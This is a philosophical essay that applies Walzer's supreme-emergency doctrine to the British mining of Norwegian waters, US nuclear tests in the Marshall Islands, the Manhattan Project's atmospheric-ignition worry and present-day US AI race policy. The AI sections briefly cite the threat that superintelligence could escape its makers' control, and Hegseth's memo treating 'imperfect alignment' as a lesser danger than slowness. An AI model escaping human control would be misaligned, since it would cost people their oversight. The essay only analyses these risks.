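Walzer accepts that Nazism had to be defeated, so his judgment of the case depends on whether Britain needed to mine Norwegian waters to defeat it. The British sincerely believed losing the ore would cripple Germany. Hitler agreed, telling a general in February 1940 that without it Germany would soon have to "wage war with wooden sticks". Both seem to have exaggerated. In any case, the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and Britain still had full confidence in its navy. It hoped for a quick victory, much as Germany had when it invaded Belgium in 1914. Walzer concludes that the mining was merely expedient.

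The British laid the mines on April 8. Germany invaded Norway the next day, responding less to the mines than to months of British planning, which Hitler's agents had followed. British troops captured Narvik and held it briefly, but German air superiority forced them to evacuate. Germany's ore supply was safe for the rest of the war, as Walzer thinks it would have been if Britain had left Norway alone. Germany occupied Norway for five years. Britain's real emergency began only with the defeats of that spring and summer.

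Churchill had expected and hoped for a German counterattack, because he thought Britain could fight better in Scandinavia than in France. This makes his plan harder to defend than one that merely put Norwegians at risk. If he had wanted only to stop the ore, a German invasion would have been an unwelcome side effect. But he also wanted to draw the Germans into Norway, so the danger to Norwegians was partly a means to his end, and the doctrine of double effect does not excuse harm used as a means.

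### Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands

American officials also claimed to be acting for everyone when they tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific. In February 1946, Navy Commodore Ben Wyatt asked the people of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, to leave their homes so that the United States could test atomic bombs there. He told them the tests would be for the good of mankind and would end all world wars. The navy moved all 167 islanders in March.

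The following year the islands became part of a United Nations trust territory under American administration. The United States promised to protect the inhabitants' health and guard them against losing their land. It therefore owed the Marshallese more than Britain had owed Norway. Marshallese President Hilda Heine reminded the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the trusteeship system was supposed to safeguard her people's wellbeing (PINA, *President Heine warns against seabed mining, calls for UN nuclear testing apology*, 2026).

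Between 1946 and 1958 the United States conducted 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, with a combined yield of more than 7,000 Hiroshima bombs. The largest, Castle Bravo, took place at Bikini on March 1, 1954. It yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected yield of about 6 megatons because its designers had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up much of the bomb's fuel, would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

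Radioactive ash fell for hours on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 100 miles to the east, and fallout also reached Utrik, farther away. Many people on Rongelap vomited, developed burns and lost their hair. The navy had moved Rongelap's people to another atoll before the first tests in 1946, but in 1954 it did not evacuate them until about two days after the explosion.

The fallout also reached a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability. Japan had no part in the test, and its fishermen, unlike the Marshallese, were not under American administration, so the *Lucky Dragon* is the clearer case of harm to a third country.

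The Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how little outsiders can rely on a sponsor's assurances about a new technology. The United States had to estimate the danger to other people before it knew how the bomb would behave, and the yield was two and a half times its estimate. A government in that position should plan warnings and evacuations for the largest yield it cannot rule out, rather than the yield it expects.

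The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and exploding Bravo in Nevada would have endangered far more people. These are serious arguments for testing hydrogen bombs, and for doing so somewhere remote, but they don't explain why the navy left people on Rongelap. In a petition to the UN a few weeks after Bravo, the Marshallese asked for the tests to stop. If the tests were absolutely necessary for the well-being of everyone in the world, they asked the United States at least to move people to a safe distance first.

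The petitioners were thus willing to consider the claim of necessity and asked for the care that Walzer requires of soldiers. According to the Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026), the Marshallese delegation told the UN Human Rights Council in October 2026 that the Trusteeship Council had responded with resolutions allowing the tests to continue. It also said that American researchers had experimented on islanders without their consent under a program called Project 4.1. President Clinton's advisory committee had looked into this and found no evidence that officials exposed the islanders in order to study them, but conducting the later research without consent was a separate wrong.

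The Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress* (2005) cites a National Cancer Institute estimate that fallout would cause about 530 cancers among the roughly 14,000 people living in the islands during the tests, in addition to the 5,600 that would have occurred anyway. This is about one extra cancer for every 26 people. ICTJ's *UN Rights Council Examines Nuclear Legacy Consequences in the Marshall Islands* (2024) reports that islanders also described miscarriages, stillbirths and severe birth defects to UN researchers. Experts disagree about how many atolls received dangerous fallout and how much of the illness it caused. But the people of Bikini and Rongelap remain displaced, and some of the people of Enewetak, the other test site, live beside a nuclear waste dump covered by a concrete dome.

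### Awards without the money to pay them

A Compact of Free Association between the United States and the Marshall Islands took effect in 1986. It ended the trusteeship and the islanders' lawsuits in American courts. The United States put $150 million into a fund as part of a "full and final settlement", and a Nuclear Claims Tribunal decided who should receive compensation. The two governments expected the fund to earn $270 million over fifteen years, but it earned about $160 million.

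By December 2004 the tribunal had awarded 1,917 people more than $87 million for injuries and had paid $71.7 million of it. Over 40 percent of these people had died before receiving the full amount. The tribunal had also made property awards to the people of Enewetak and Bikini, of which $949 million remained unpaid. Its awards have since passed $2.3 billion, and no claimant has received full compensation.

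Some of these awards may be too high. The Congressional Research Service found that the tribunal had valued lost land using rents the Marshallese government had set well above market levels, and had charged continuing rent on land the bombs had destroyed. The United States had also spent more than $500 million on compensation, health care, cleanup and related programs, although Marshallese officials say much of this money paid for research that did not directly help the islanders.

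A more basic problem is that the settlement was less fair because the Marshall Islands signed it without knowing the size of most of the bombs the United States had exploded on its land. The settlement allowed the islands to ask for more money if damage came to light that nobody could reasonably have identified in 1986. They did so in 2000, pointing out that the United States had declassified the yields of 66 of the 67 tests only in the early 1990s. The Bush administration replied in 2004 that this did not count as a change of circumstances, but the objection about fairness holds whatever the legal merits of that reply.

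The United States has compensated its own citizens better. The tribunal modeled its injury awards on American programs, including the one for people downwind of the Nevada tests. But an approved claimant from Utah received the whole payment, while a Marshallese claimant received installments that depended on how much money was left in the fund. PINA's *Marshalls ‘astounded’ at exclusion from U.S nuclear compensation plan* (2023) reported the Marshallese reaction to being left out of an American plan to expand compensation.

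### Consultation, consent and shared benefit

Wyatt consulted the Bikinians in the sense that he asked them to leave. But he spoke for the military power that controlled their islands, and American officials had already chosen the site. The islanders could hardly refuse, and nobody told them that their descendants would still be unable to live there eighty years later. Consultation can make a program safer if officials listen, as the 1954 petition shows, but it does not make an imposed risk voluntary.

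Consent could justify exposing another country to risk, if the people at risk understood the danger and were free to refuse. A fully informed Marshallese government that was free to say no might have leased an uninhabited atoll to the United States and arranged for everyone nearby to leave. The United States would then have needed no emergency to justify testing nuclear weapons there. But the United States was the islanders' trustee, and a trustee cannot consent on their behalf to a risk that serves its own interests. UN supervision did not solve this problem, because the islands were a "strategic" trust territory under the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

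Consent also has limits. A national government that accepts a test site may be sacrificing one atoll for the rest of the country, and it cannot consent for Japanese fishermen. If every country that fallout might reach had to agree, any one of them could block a program. Nozick raises the same problem about requiring everyone's consent to other people's cars. It seems reasonable to require consent from people who face a serious local danger and to handle small, widespread risks through agreed limits. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They kept testing underground, so the treaty protected other countries from most of the fallout without forcing any of its parties to give up its program.

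Sharing the benefit is a weaker remedy. Under Hansson's rule, a government may expose outsiders to a risk if they belong to a fair system that works to their advantage. A country that asks for a nuclear guarantee and has a real say in the arrangement might meet this condition. The Marshallese bore some of the worst risks of American deterrence but had almost no say in it, and any protection they received was no greater than that of Americans who lived far from any test site.

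A nuclear power that claims to act for all free nations also has to consider what those nations say. Bass notes that 122 states, none with nuclear weapons, endorsed a treaty in 2017 to prohibit them. Japan and nearly all of NATO stayed out of the negotiations, and many of these countries rely on American weapons for their security. The United States can fairly claim to act for allies who want its protection, but not for countries that have rejected nuclear weapons altogether. If it endangers people in those countries, it needs a justification that does not depend on their supposed gratitude.

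## Risk imposed on future people and on humanity as a whole

People who will live centuries from now cannot refuse a risk or demand compensation afterwards, as other countries can. A dangerous program could leave them a ruined world or prevent them from existing, yet its defenders also claim to act for them. Walzer values a political community partly because its members will pass their way of life on to their children. In his account of the bombing of Germany, the leader who accepts the wager believes that otherwise "our history will be nullified and our future condemned".

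A program that could cause human extinction threatens every way of life, including the one that the government wanted to save. Walzer recognizes in "Emergency ethics" that extinction would be worse than the loss of our community, which he says would be a greater loss than any we can imagine "except for the destruction of humanity itself".

### The worse-disaster limit

In a supreme emergency, Walzer lets leaders judge actions by their consequences, which he calls "the utilitarianism of extremity", as long as they do not cause an even worse disaster. This limit hardly mattered in 1940, because British bombers could not have destroyed humanity. It becomes the main test for a program with global risks, because the program may create a greater danger than it averts.

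Walzer forbids leaders to produce a worse disaster, but a program usually produces only a chance of one. If his limit covers only disasters that leaders expect to happen, a program with a 40 percent chance of ending human life would pass. If it covers any chance at all, almost nothing would pass. A more sensible reading weighs each loss by its probability. Let:

- *d* be the fall in the probability that the community is destroyed
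- *C* be how bad that loss would be
- *r* be the added probability of human extinction
- *H* be how bad extinction would be

The program passes only if *rH* < *dC*, or *r* < *d* × *C*/*H*. Passing is not enough to justify the program, because the government must also show that the danger is imminent and that it has no alternative.

Suppose the program makes the community's destruction 10 percentage points less likely. The highest risk of extinction it may add then depends on how much worse extinction would be:

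| Badness of extinction | *r* must stay below |
|---|---|
| *H* = 25*C* | 0.4% |
| *H* = 10,000*C* | 0.001% |

The lower ratio fits a country of 320 million people in a world of 8 billion, counting only people alive now. The higher ratio would fit the same country if extinction also prevented about 3.2 trillion future lives. That is how many people would live over the next 32,000 years if the population stayed at today's level and everyone lived to eighty.

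The comparison counts humanity's descendants but not the country's because other people would probably settle the country's land eventually and have children there, while an extinction would leave nobody to do this. With resettlement, the world's future population might end up almost as large as it would have been otherwise. If nobody ever took the place of the country's descendants, both losses would grow in proportion and the ratio would stay at 25.

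*r* is a net figure. If the rival's technology could itself end human life and the program makes that less likely, the government may subtract the risk the program prevents from the risk it adds. But the government should not accept weaker evidence for the risk prevented than for the risk added.

Two rival programs can also fail the test together even if each passes it separately. Suppose that each has *d* at 10 percent and *r* at 0.3 percent, and that *H* is 25*C*. Each program passes if its government takes the other program as given. But if the two programs cancel each other out, neither country is safer than if both had abstained, and everyone on Earth bears an extra risk of about 0.6 percent.

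Some people may think that extinction outranks the loss of any number of communities, so that no ratio can express the difference. In that case *d* no longer matters, and a program passes only if it adds nothing to the risk of extinction, however many nations it would save. Applied strictly, this view would require a government to let its whole people die rather than raise the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Walzer could hardly accept that, since he denies that leaders may sacrifice their countrymen to uphold the moral law. The view is more plausible if it ignores risks below some minimum, but small risks add up. A thousand independent programs with a 0.001 percent risk each would together carry a risk of about 1 percent.

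Walzer would probably dislike the formula. In the lecture he complains that utilitarians find it too easy to "juggle the figures", because people exaggerate the benefit to their own side and understate the harm to the other. The formula makes this easy, because *d* measures a benefit to one country and *r* a harm to everyone. Suppose officials estimate *d* at 10 percent and *r* at 0.05 percent, with *H* at 25*C*. The expected benefit is then eight times the expected harm. If *d* is really 2 percent and *r* is 0.5 percent, the expected harm is more than six times the expected benefit.

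He compares the judgment to a jury's instead. "No great precision is required", he says, because jurors in a capital case look for overwhelming certainty and not a 51 percent probability of guilt. This standard is good for deciding whether a community is really in danger but too lax for deciding whether a program is safe. Jurors who were 99.6 percent sure of guilt would presumably convict, but a government that was 99.6 percent sure its program would not end human life would only just meet the limit in the first row of the table.

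### McMahan's principle

McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, proposed a rule that requires less precise numbers. Under this rule, one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. This holds only if the lesser danger does not increase significantly more than the worse one decreases, and the policy has no other bad effects that outweigh its advantage.

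McMahan applied this to nuclear war and Soviet domination. Suppose disarmament would cut the risk of nuclear war from 10 percent to 4 percent and raise the risk of Soviet domination from 2 percent to 9 percent. Disarmament would still be the better policy, because nuclear war is so much worse than domination that a six-point cut in its risk outweighs a seven-point rise in the risk of domination. He concluded that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons and rely on strong conventional defenses than to continue its deterrence policy of the time. He left open whether keeping a very small arsenal might be better than either.

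The conclusion depends heavily on the factual claim that disarming would not raise the risk of domination by much more than it lowered the risk of war. McMahan admitted that any estimate of the increase in the risk of domination was speculative, and Ukraine's experience since it gave up its Soviet weapons is a reason to worry about that risk. The principle itself does not depend on the facts about any one country.

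Kavka, who defended deterrence, had a rival rule for cases in which nobody has reliable figures but people can still rank the dangers. He would choose whatever makes it least likely that any disaster happens at all. A peacetime program can make the two rules come apart from each other and from Walzer's limit:

- **With the program:** a 1 percent chance of extinction and a 5 percent chance that only the community is destroyed.
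- **Without it:** no chance of extinction and a 15 percent chance that the community is destroyed.

Kavka's rule favors the program, because the chance of disaster is 6 percent with it and 15 percent without it. Walzer's limit rules the program out if extinction is 25 times as bad, since the added risk is more than twice the maximum in the table. McMahan's principle doesn't settle the question, because abandoning the program would raise the lesser danger by ten points to lower the worse one by a single point. But he also says that the more important it is to prevent the worse outcome, the more of the lesser danger we should accept to prevent it. The formula is based on the same idea, which seems right. Kavka's rule treats losing a country and losing everyone as equally worth avoiding, which is hard to defend when the gap between them is this large.

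McMahan also answers the patriotic argument that if each of us would risk death to defend our country, all of us should be willing to risk destruction together. He replies that a soldier may be willing to die only because he assumes others will survive, so his willingness to risk his own life does not show that he would risk everyone's.

### People who would otherwise not exist

A defender of deterrence could use McMahan's concern for future people to argue against him. People who grow up under a tyrant suffer, but people who never exist lose nothing. If so, a government that risks human extinction to keep future generations free imposes no risk on those generations.

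McMahan thinks this overlooks the non-identity problem, discovered by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Who is born depends on which couples meet and when they conceive, because a different egg or sperm produces a different child. If the Soviet Union had come to dominate the world, people everywhere would have led different lives and had different children. Eventually, everyone alive would have been someone who would not have existed in a free world. Provided their lives were worth living, these people could not say that domination had made them worse off, because they would not have existed without it. *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem* (McMahan 2021) makes the same point about large changes in energy and social policy.

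The non-identity problem complicates both the case for a dangerous program and the case against it. A government cannot say that it is rescuing particular descendants from a rival, since most of the people it has in mind would not exist if the rival won. Similarly, if the program poisons farmland for three centuries, the people who live there in 2300 probably owe their existence to the history that the program helped to shape, so they cannot easily say that it harmed them overall.

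It would be absurd to conclude that the government may poison the land. McMahan shows why by comparing two policies. The short-term policy gives present people a small benefit but lowers the quality of life in the further future, though lives remain worth living. The long-term policy gives present people no extra benefit but keeps the quality of life high indefinitely. The short-term policy seems clearly wrong, even though it is worse for nobody who ever lives, because it also changes who is born later. McMahan therefore rejects what he calls the Complainant Requirement, the principle that an act is wrong only if it is bad or worse for someone.

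The non-identity problem thus weakens the complaint that the program made a particular future person worse off, but does not show that the program is acceptable. It has no effect on the complaints of people already alive. A program that ended human life next year would kill eight billion of them, and the 25-to-1 ratio includes only those people.

Whether the ratio should be much higher depends on why it matters that future people exist. McMahan offers several reasons. Our lives would lose much of their meaning if we expected to be the last generation, because we rely on later people to continue what we have begun. The development of human culture may also be valuable in itself. His most controversial reason is that creating someone with a good life is good for that person, which gives us some reason to do it. He infers this from the premise that creating someone whose life will be utterly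 miserable is wrong because it is bad for that person.

Taken alone, that last argument implies that letting humanity die out could be as bad as failing to settle a second planet that would double the number of future people, since both might prevent equally many good lives. But extinction seems far worse. McMahan explains the difference by the loss of meaning and culture, which only extinction involves. He also wants to avoid Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", that a large enough population with barely good lives would be better than any smaller population with excellent ones. He therefore treats the number of lives and their quality as separate values, and thinks there is no objectively correct rate of exchange between them. Anyone who puts *H* at 10,000*C* by counting trillions of possible lives assumes that there is such a rate.

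Walzer does not need to settle this dispute, because the continuity he values does not depend on which individuals carry on a way of life. The non-identity problem therefore leaves his reason for saving a community intact. But he must then apply the same reasoning to humanity's continuity. A government that counts unborn citizens when it describes the danger from a rival must also count unborn people everywhere when it describes the danger from its own program.

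As Rohlfing explains, the American political scientist Joseph Nye thinks people now alive must leave later generations about as good a chance of surviving, and of enjoying other important goods, as they have themselves. This approach avoids comparing totals. *Endangering Humanity* proposes an international crime of "postericide", committed through systematic conduct, either intentional or reckless, that is fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. As with drunk driving, prosecutors would not have to wait for a victim.

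In practice, hardly anyone has a reason to enforce the worse-disaster limit, and these proposals would help with that. Rendall (2021), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that future generations would be the largest group of victims of a major nuclear war, yet voters and politicians today give little thought to the harm to them.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project's scientists had to apply something like Walzer's limit in practice. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, California, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the air. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, so if nitrogen nuclei fused and released enough energy to make their neighbors fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Some scientists also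 worried about the hydrogen in the oceans.

Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a physicist and one of the project's leaders. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men decided that the danger of a German bomb meant they had to continue while they tried to quantify the risk.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculations in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the heated air with the rate at which the air's electrons lose energy by giving off radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where the physics was uncertain, such as how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature, though the margin became small at around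 100 billion degrees. In the abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces, they concluded that no self-propagating chain of reactions was "likely to be started". Reaching dangerous temperatures would take bombs far larger than any then under consideration, and even with such bombs, another form of energy loss would stop the reaction.

But the report also mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. It warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

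Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, gave the public a simpler explanation. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around a bomb at about one million degrees, compared with twenty million at the center of an ordinary star. Even at twenty million degrees, the most likely reactions would produce less energy than was lost, by a factor of at least 10²⁶. Stars also contain the elements found in air and water, and they burn them over millions or billions of years instead of exploding. Bethe acknowledged that this comparison relied partly on theory, because nobody had measured the temperature inside a star.

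### Three in a million

Compton discussed the danger with the novelist Pearl Buck, who published the interview in 1959. By her account he told her it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. That sounds like the view that extinction outranks any other loss. But Buck's article also gave a figure for the risk, and later writers disagree about what it was:

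- **An estimate:** Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reports that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million.
- **A threshold:** Nautilus reports that Compton wanted the project to go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million.

The second figure is nine times the first, and a threshold is different from an estimate. In a later account, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Horgan writes only that Compton "allegedly" gave the odds. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain before the test and had worried only that the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, might fail.

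The difference matters if extinction is 10,000 times as bad as losing a community. A one-in-three-million risk of extinction would then pass Walzer's limit if the bomb made national destruction at least 0.34 percentage points less likely, while a three-in-a-million risk would require a reduction of more than three points. If Compton would have accepted any risk below three in a million in return for a ten-point reduction, he was treating extinction as about 33,000 times as bad. That ratio is very high, but it does not give avoiding extinction the absolute priority that his remark about the Nazis suggests.

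By the day of the test, these calculations could no longer justify the risk. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, and Walzer denies that Japan posed a comparable threat. The bomb had no emergency left to end, so *d* was close to zero, and so was the highest permissible *r*. The test was defensible on this point only if the physicists were right that ignition was impossible.

### Knowing that the limit is met

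Sandin asks how people acting in an emergency could know that they are not about to cause something worse. The ignition problem is a partly encouraging example. The scientists were in a hurry, but they had three years and did not need an exact probability. They could make assumptions that favored disaster and check whether it would still not happen.

A risk calculation can be wrong. If one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, and one in a thousand of those mistakes conceals a real catastrophe, the remaining risk is one in a million, however small the calculated risk. The mistake about lithium-7 made Castle Bravo two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, but an error of that size would be negligible against a margin of 10²⁶. A government that cannot calculate a risk exactly should therefore ask how badly wrong its experts would have to be for a catastrophe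 to occur. It should ask again whenever the technology changes, as Bethe recommended doing before any test of an improved bomb.

This method works best for physical processes. We cannot use evidence from stars to predict what a hostile government will do when it learns about a weapon, or whether a secret will stay secret. Bethe thought the danger of the atmosphere catching fire was trivial compared with the danger that nations would fight a war with atomic bombs before they learned to settle their differences. McMahan later listed ways deterrence itself made such a war more likely, including false alarms, the spread of weapons to other countries and competition to develop new ones. He noted that most scientists thought even a nuclear war was unlikely to end the human race, though it would greatly reduce the number of future people and the quality of their lives.

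These dangers belong in *r* as well, or in a similar term for catastrophes that humanity would survive. The government did not directly intend them, but it made them possible by building the bomb. When Compton and Oppenheimer asked whether the first explosion could destroy the world, they could use physics to find the answer, but they could not use it to predict what other governments would do once they had bombs too.

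## Emergency arguments for AI programs

American officials now compare their AI programs to the Manhattan Project, although the United States is at peace with China, the rival they want to beat. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this recommendation alongside President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper opposes a race, partly because AGI might soon lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and its makers might lose control of it.

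Nobody seems to have applied Walzer's doctrine by name to an AI race, but many people now discuss the race in similar terms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, they see being first to superintelligence as "a matter of survival and deterrence". Anyone assessing an argument from supreme emergency has to reconstruct it from such claims.

### A reconstruction of the argument

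In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the view that a country, usually the United States, should race to build AGI. It typically rests on four assumptions, including that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage and that another country is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat racing as a matter of national self-interest, which might be a good enough reason to spend money. A government that wants to override people's rights needs a longer argument:

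1. The first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage over every other country.
2. A hostile rival is trying to build it, or soon will be.
3. If the rival succeeds first, it will probably destroy or enslave our community.
4. We must act now, because we could never catch up with a rival that had pulled ahead.
5. No agreement, deterrent or defense would remove the danger.
6. A program of our own probably would, but only if it moves so fast that it violates some people's right not to be put at risk.
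7. The program would not create a worse danger than the one it averts.

The conclusion is that the government may override the rights of the people its program endangers, although it still wrongs them.

People disagree about the facts behind most of these premises. On the first premise, Rendall and his coauthors report a worry that advanced AI could help a country locate its rivals' missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defense, leaving those rivals without a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures, and others expect spies to erase any lead. On the second, Rendall and his coauthors think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* summarizes an objection by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who regards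 the race as largely a story promoted in the West. He fears that the story could come true because it gives people an excuse to cut corners on safety.

The fourth premise depends on whether AI will speed up its own development. AI coding agents are already crucial to building new AI systems. If each generation helps to build the next one faster, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could catch up. That would create a last window of opportunity, but nobody knows when it will end. Many experts expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

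The premises also conflict with one another. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the same assumptions that might motivate a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. A technology powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage is also powerful enough to provoke a war, escape its makers' control or concentrate power dangerously in the winning country. The paper therefore models the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. This weakens the fifth premise, because an agreement that both sides trusted would remove the danger. A defender can answer, as Walzer did about nuclear disarmament, that one country can run a program alone but restraint requires both.

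*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that a state that builds a highly capable AI directly threatens the survival of other states if it controls the AI, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Chinese officials could therefore make the same argument, using all seven premises with the countries reversed.

### The energy emergency

On January 20, 2025, the day he took office, Trump issued *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (White House, 2025). In it he described the country's energy supply as inadequate and called this an "imminent and growing" and "unusual and extraordinary" threat. The wording resembles Walzer's definition, but "unusual and extraordinary" is standard in American emergency law, and the dangers Trump listed include high energy prices.

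The order refers to the energy needed to power "the next generation of technology" but does not mention AI. *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense* (Behr and Kirkland, 2025) immediately connected it to the technology industry's growing demand for electricity. In April 2025, Trump signed a related order on the electric grid that named AI data centers as a cause of that demand. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Federal Register (2025) lists a notice about this one dated January 12, 2026, eight days before its first anniversary, and a further order that February.

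The declaration mainly affects permits. Trump told agencies to use emergency procedures for energy projects that would fill in wetlands or harm endangered species. A committee that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act must meet at least quarterly and make an initial decision on each application within 20 days. Agencies may also recommend using eminent domain, the government's power to take private land for public use.

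None of this resembles permission to attack the innocent. Permit rules give officials time to find out whom a project might harm, and often give residents a chance to object. If officials hurry, people near a new power plant may breathe dirtier air, but nobody is trying to hurt them. Eminent domain comes closest to overriding a right in Walzer's sense, because the government must pay the owner for what it takes. But governments take land for ordinary roads on the same terms, so they don't need a supreme emergency to take it for a power line.

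### The Genesis Mission

Ten months later Trump launched a national program to use AI in scientific research. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he wrote that America was in a race for "global technology dominance" and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He directed the Department of Energy to build a platform that trains AI models on federal scientific data and uses AI agents to test hypotheses. The department had 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem from a list covering fields such as biotechnology and nuclear energy.

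Despite the comparison, Trump declared no emergency in this order and waived no rules. He told officials to follow existing law on privacy, secrecy and exports and to vet the platform's users carefully, so the order needs no special permission. His reasons also differed from those of the Manhattan Project's scientists, who feared a German bomb. He hoped for faster discoveries, stronger national security, more productive workers and a better return on research spending. A government may pursue all of these, but it cannot override anyone's rights for the sake of productivity.

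Trump's instructions cover who may use the platform in much more detail than what users may do with it. They encourage AI-directed experiments in robotic laboratories, and some of those experiments could be hazardous in a field like biotechnology. The energy secretary must report every year on the platform's capabilities, users and discoveries, but Trump did not ask for a list of accidents or near misses.

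### "As if we were at war"

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth went further in a January 9, 2026 memorandum on the military's AI strategy (Department of War 2026). He told senior officials to approach "risk tradeoffs" and other subjective questions "as if we were at war", and to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully behave as people intend.

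Hegseth listed the obstacles he wanted to remove, including testing and certification, security approvals for new software, and rules on contracting, hiring and data sharing. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. In a speech reported by Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks" and was "blowing up these barriers".

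Hegseth asked for wartime latitude in peacetime. But Walzer does not think that war by itself releases soldiers from their duty of care toward civilians. Frank Richards was at war when he shouted a warning into the cellar. For an army that uses AI to choose targets, testing is one of the main ways to take such care, because an officer who doesn't know how often a system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier cannot know whom he is endangering. Hegseth wanted to loosen a precaution that helps soldiers avoid killing civilians by mistake, though he did not ask anyone to attack civilians and he left statutes in force. Bellamy would allow a country close to defeat to loosen that precaution, but officials acting "as if" the country were at war can do so without showing that it is in any danger.

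Hegseth's rule about speed covers everything from an office assistant for three million employees to software that helps plan attacks. He may be right about some of these systems, since delay can get soldiers killed and some requirements are probably just paperwork. But under ordinary proportionality, the department would weigh speed against safety separately for each system, because a mistake by the assistant might waste an afternoon and a mistake in an attack could kill a family. In the public part of the memo, Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast the department adopts AI but no matching reports on failures.

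Neither he nor Trump waived a consent requirement, because the people AI might endanger never had a right to be asked. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute, notes that more than 120 countries support a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons. The United States opposes even discussing one, as premature or unnecessary.

### Companies without public office

Private companies develop most advanced AI and decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it, so they impose much of the risk. Walzer gives his permission only to people in political office, and similar limits are much older than his doctrine. The Heritage Foundation (2026) quotes Saint Augustine, who reserved the power to declare war for the supreme authority, and infers that war must not be left to companies or mobs. The reason behind that rule also applies to other decisions that could cause many deaths. Bass's least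 bad proliferator has a government that its citizens can punish, but citizens cannot vote out the chief executive of an AI company.

Executives nevertheless make such arguments. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei mostly asserts the danger and doesn't explain which capabilities matter or how long a lead would have to last. Bauschard also sees a contradiction, because Amodei warns in the same essay that AI could escape human control.

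An executive might reply that catastrophe is less likely if the most careful company gets there first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this reasoning "benevolent preemption", or the "Savior's Trap". Every company can believe that it is the most careful, but at most one of them can be right. Even that company might make things worse by joining. Suppose its own AI would carry a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and its only competitor's would carry 10 percent, and that each would have an even chance of finishing first:

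- **The company stays out:** the competitor finishes alone, and the risk is 10 percent.
- **It joins and nobody hurries:** 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 percent.
- **It joins and both hurry,** raising their risks to 8 and 14 percent: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 14 = 11 percent.

The company is safer than its competitor in all three cases, but it reduces the danger only if competition does not make both careless.

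A company could act with a government's authority if the government commissioned the work. During the Second World War, DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford for the US government, which had chosen the goal and could answer for it. AI companies usually build models for the public first, and the Pentagon buys them later. Buying a model does not authorize the risks the company took while developing it.

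Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Participants in each race use the other as an excuse. Executives point to China, while Hegseth wrote that the pace of America's private sector was fueling the military race. If American companies contribute to the urgency, the American government could reduce it without depending on China by slowing them, though this might also shrink America's lead.

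Hegseth also wants to remove a restraint that some companies place on the government. New contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a model, regardless of the company's policies. Officials may reasonably dislike giving a private firm a veto over a legal operation. But a company does not need public authority to refuse to sell its product for a particular use, as it does to expose strangers to serious danger.

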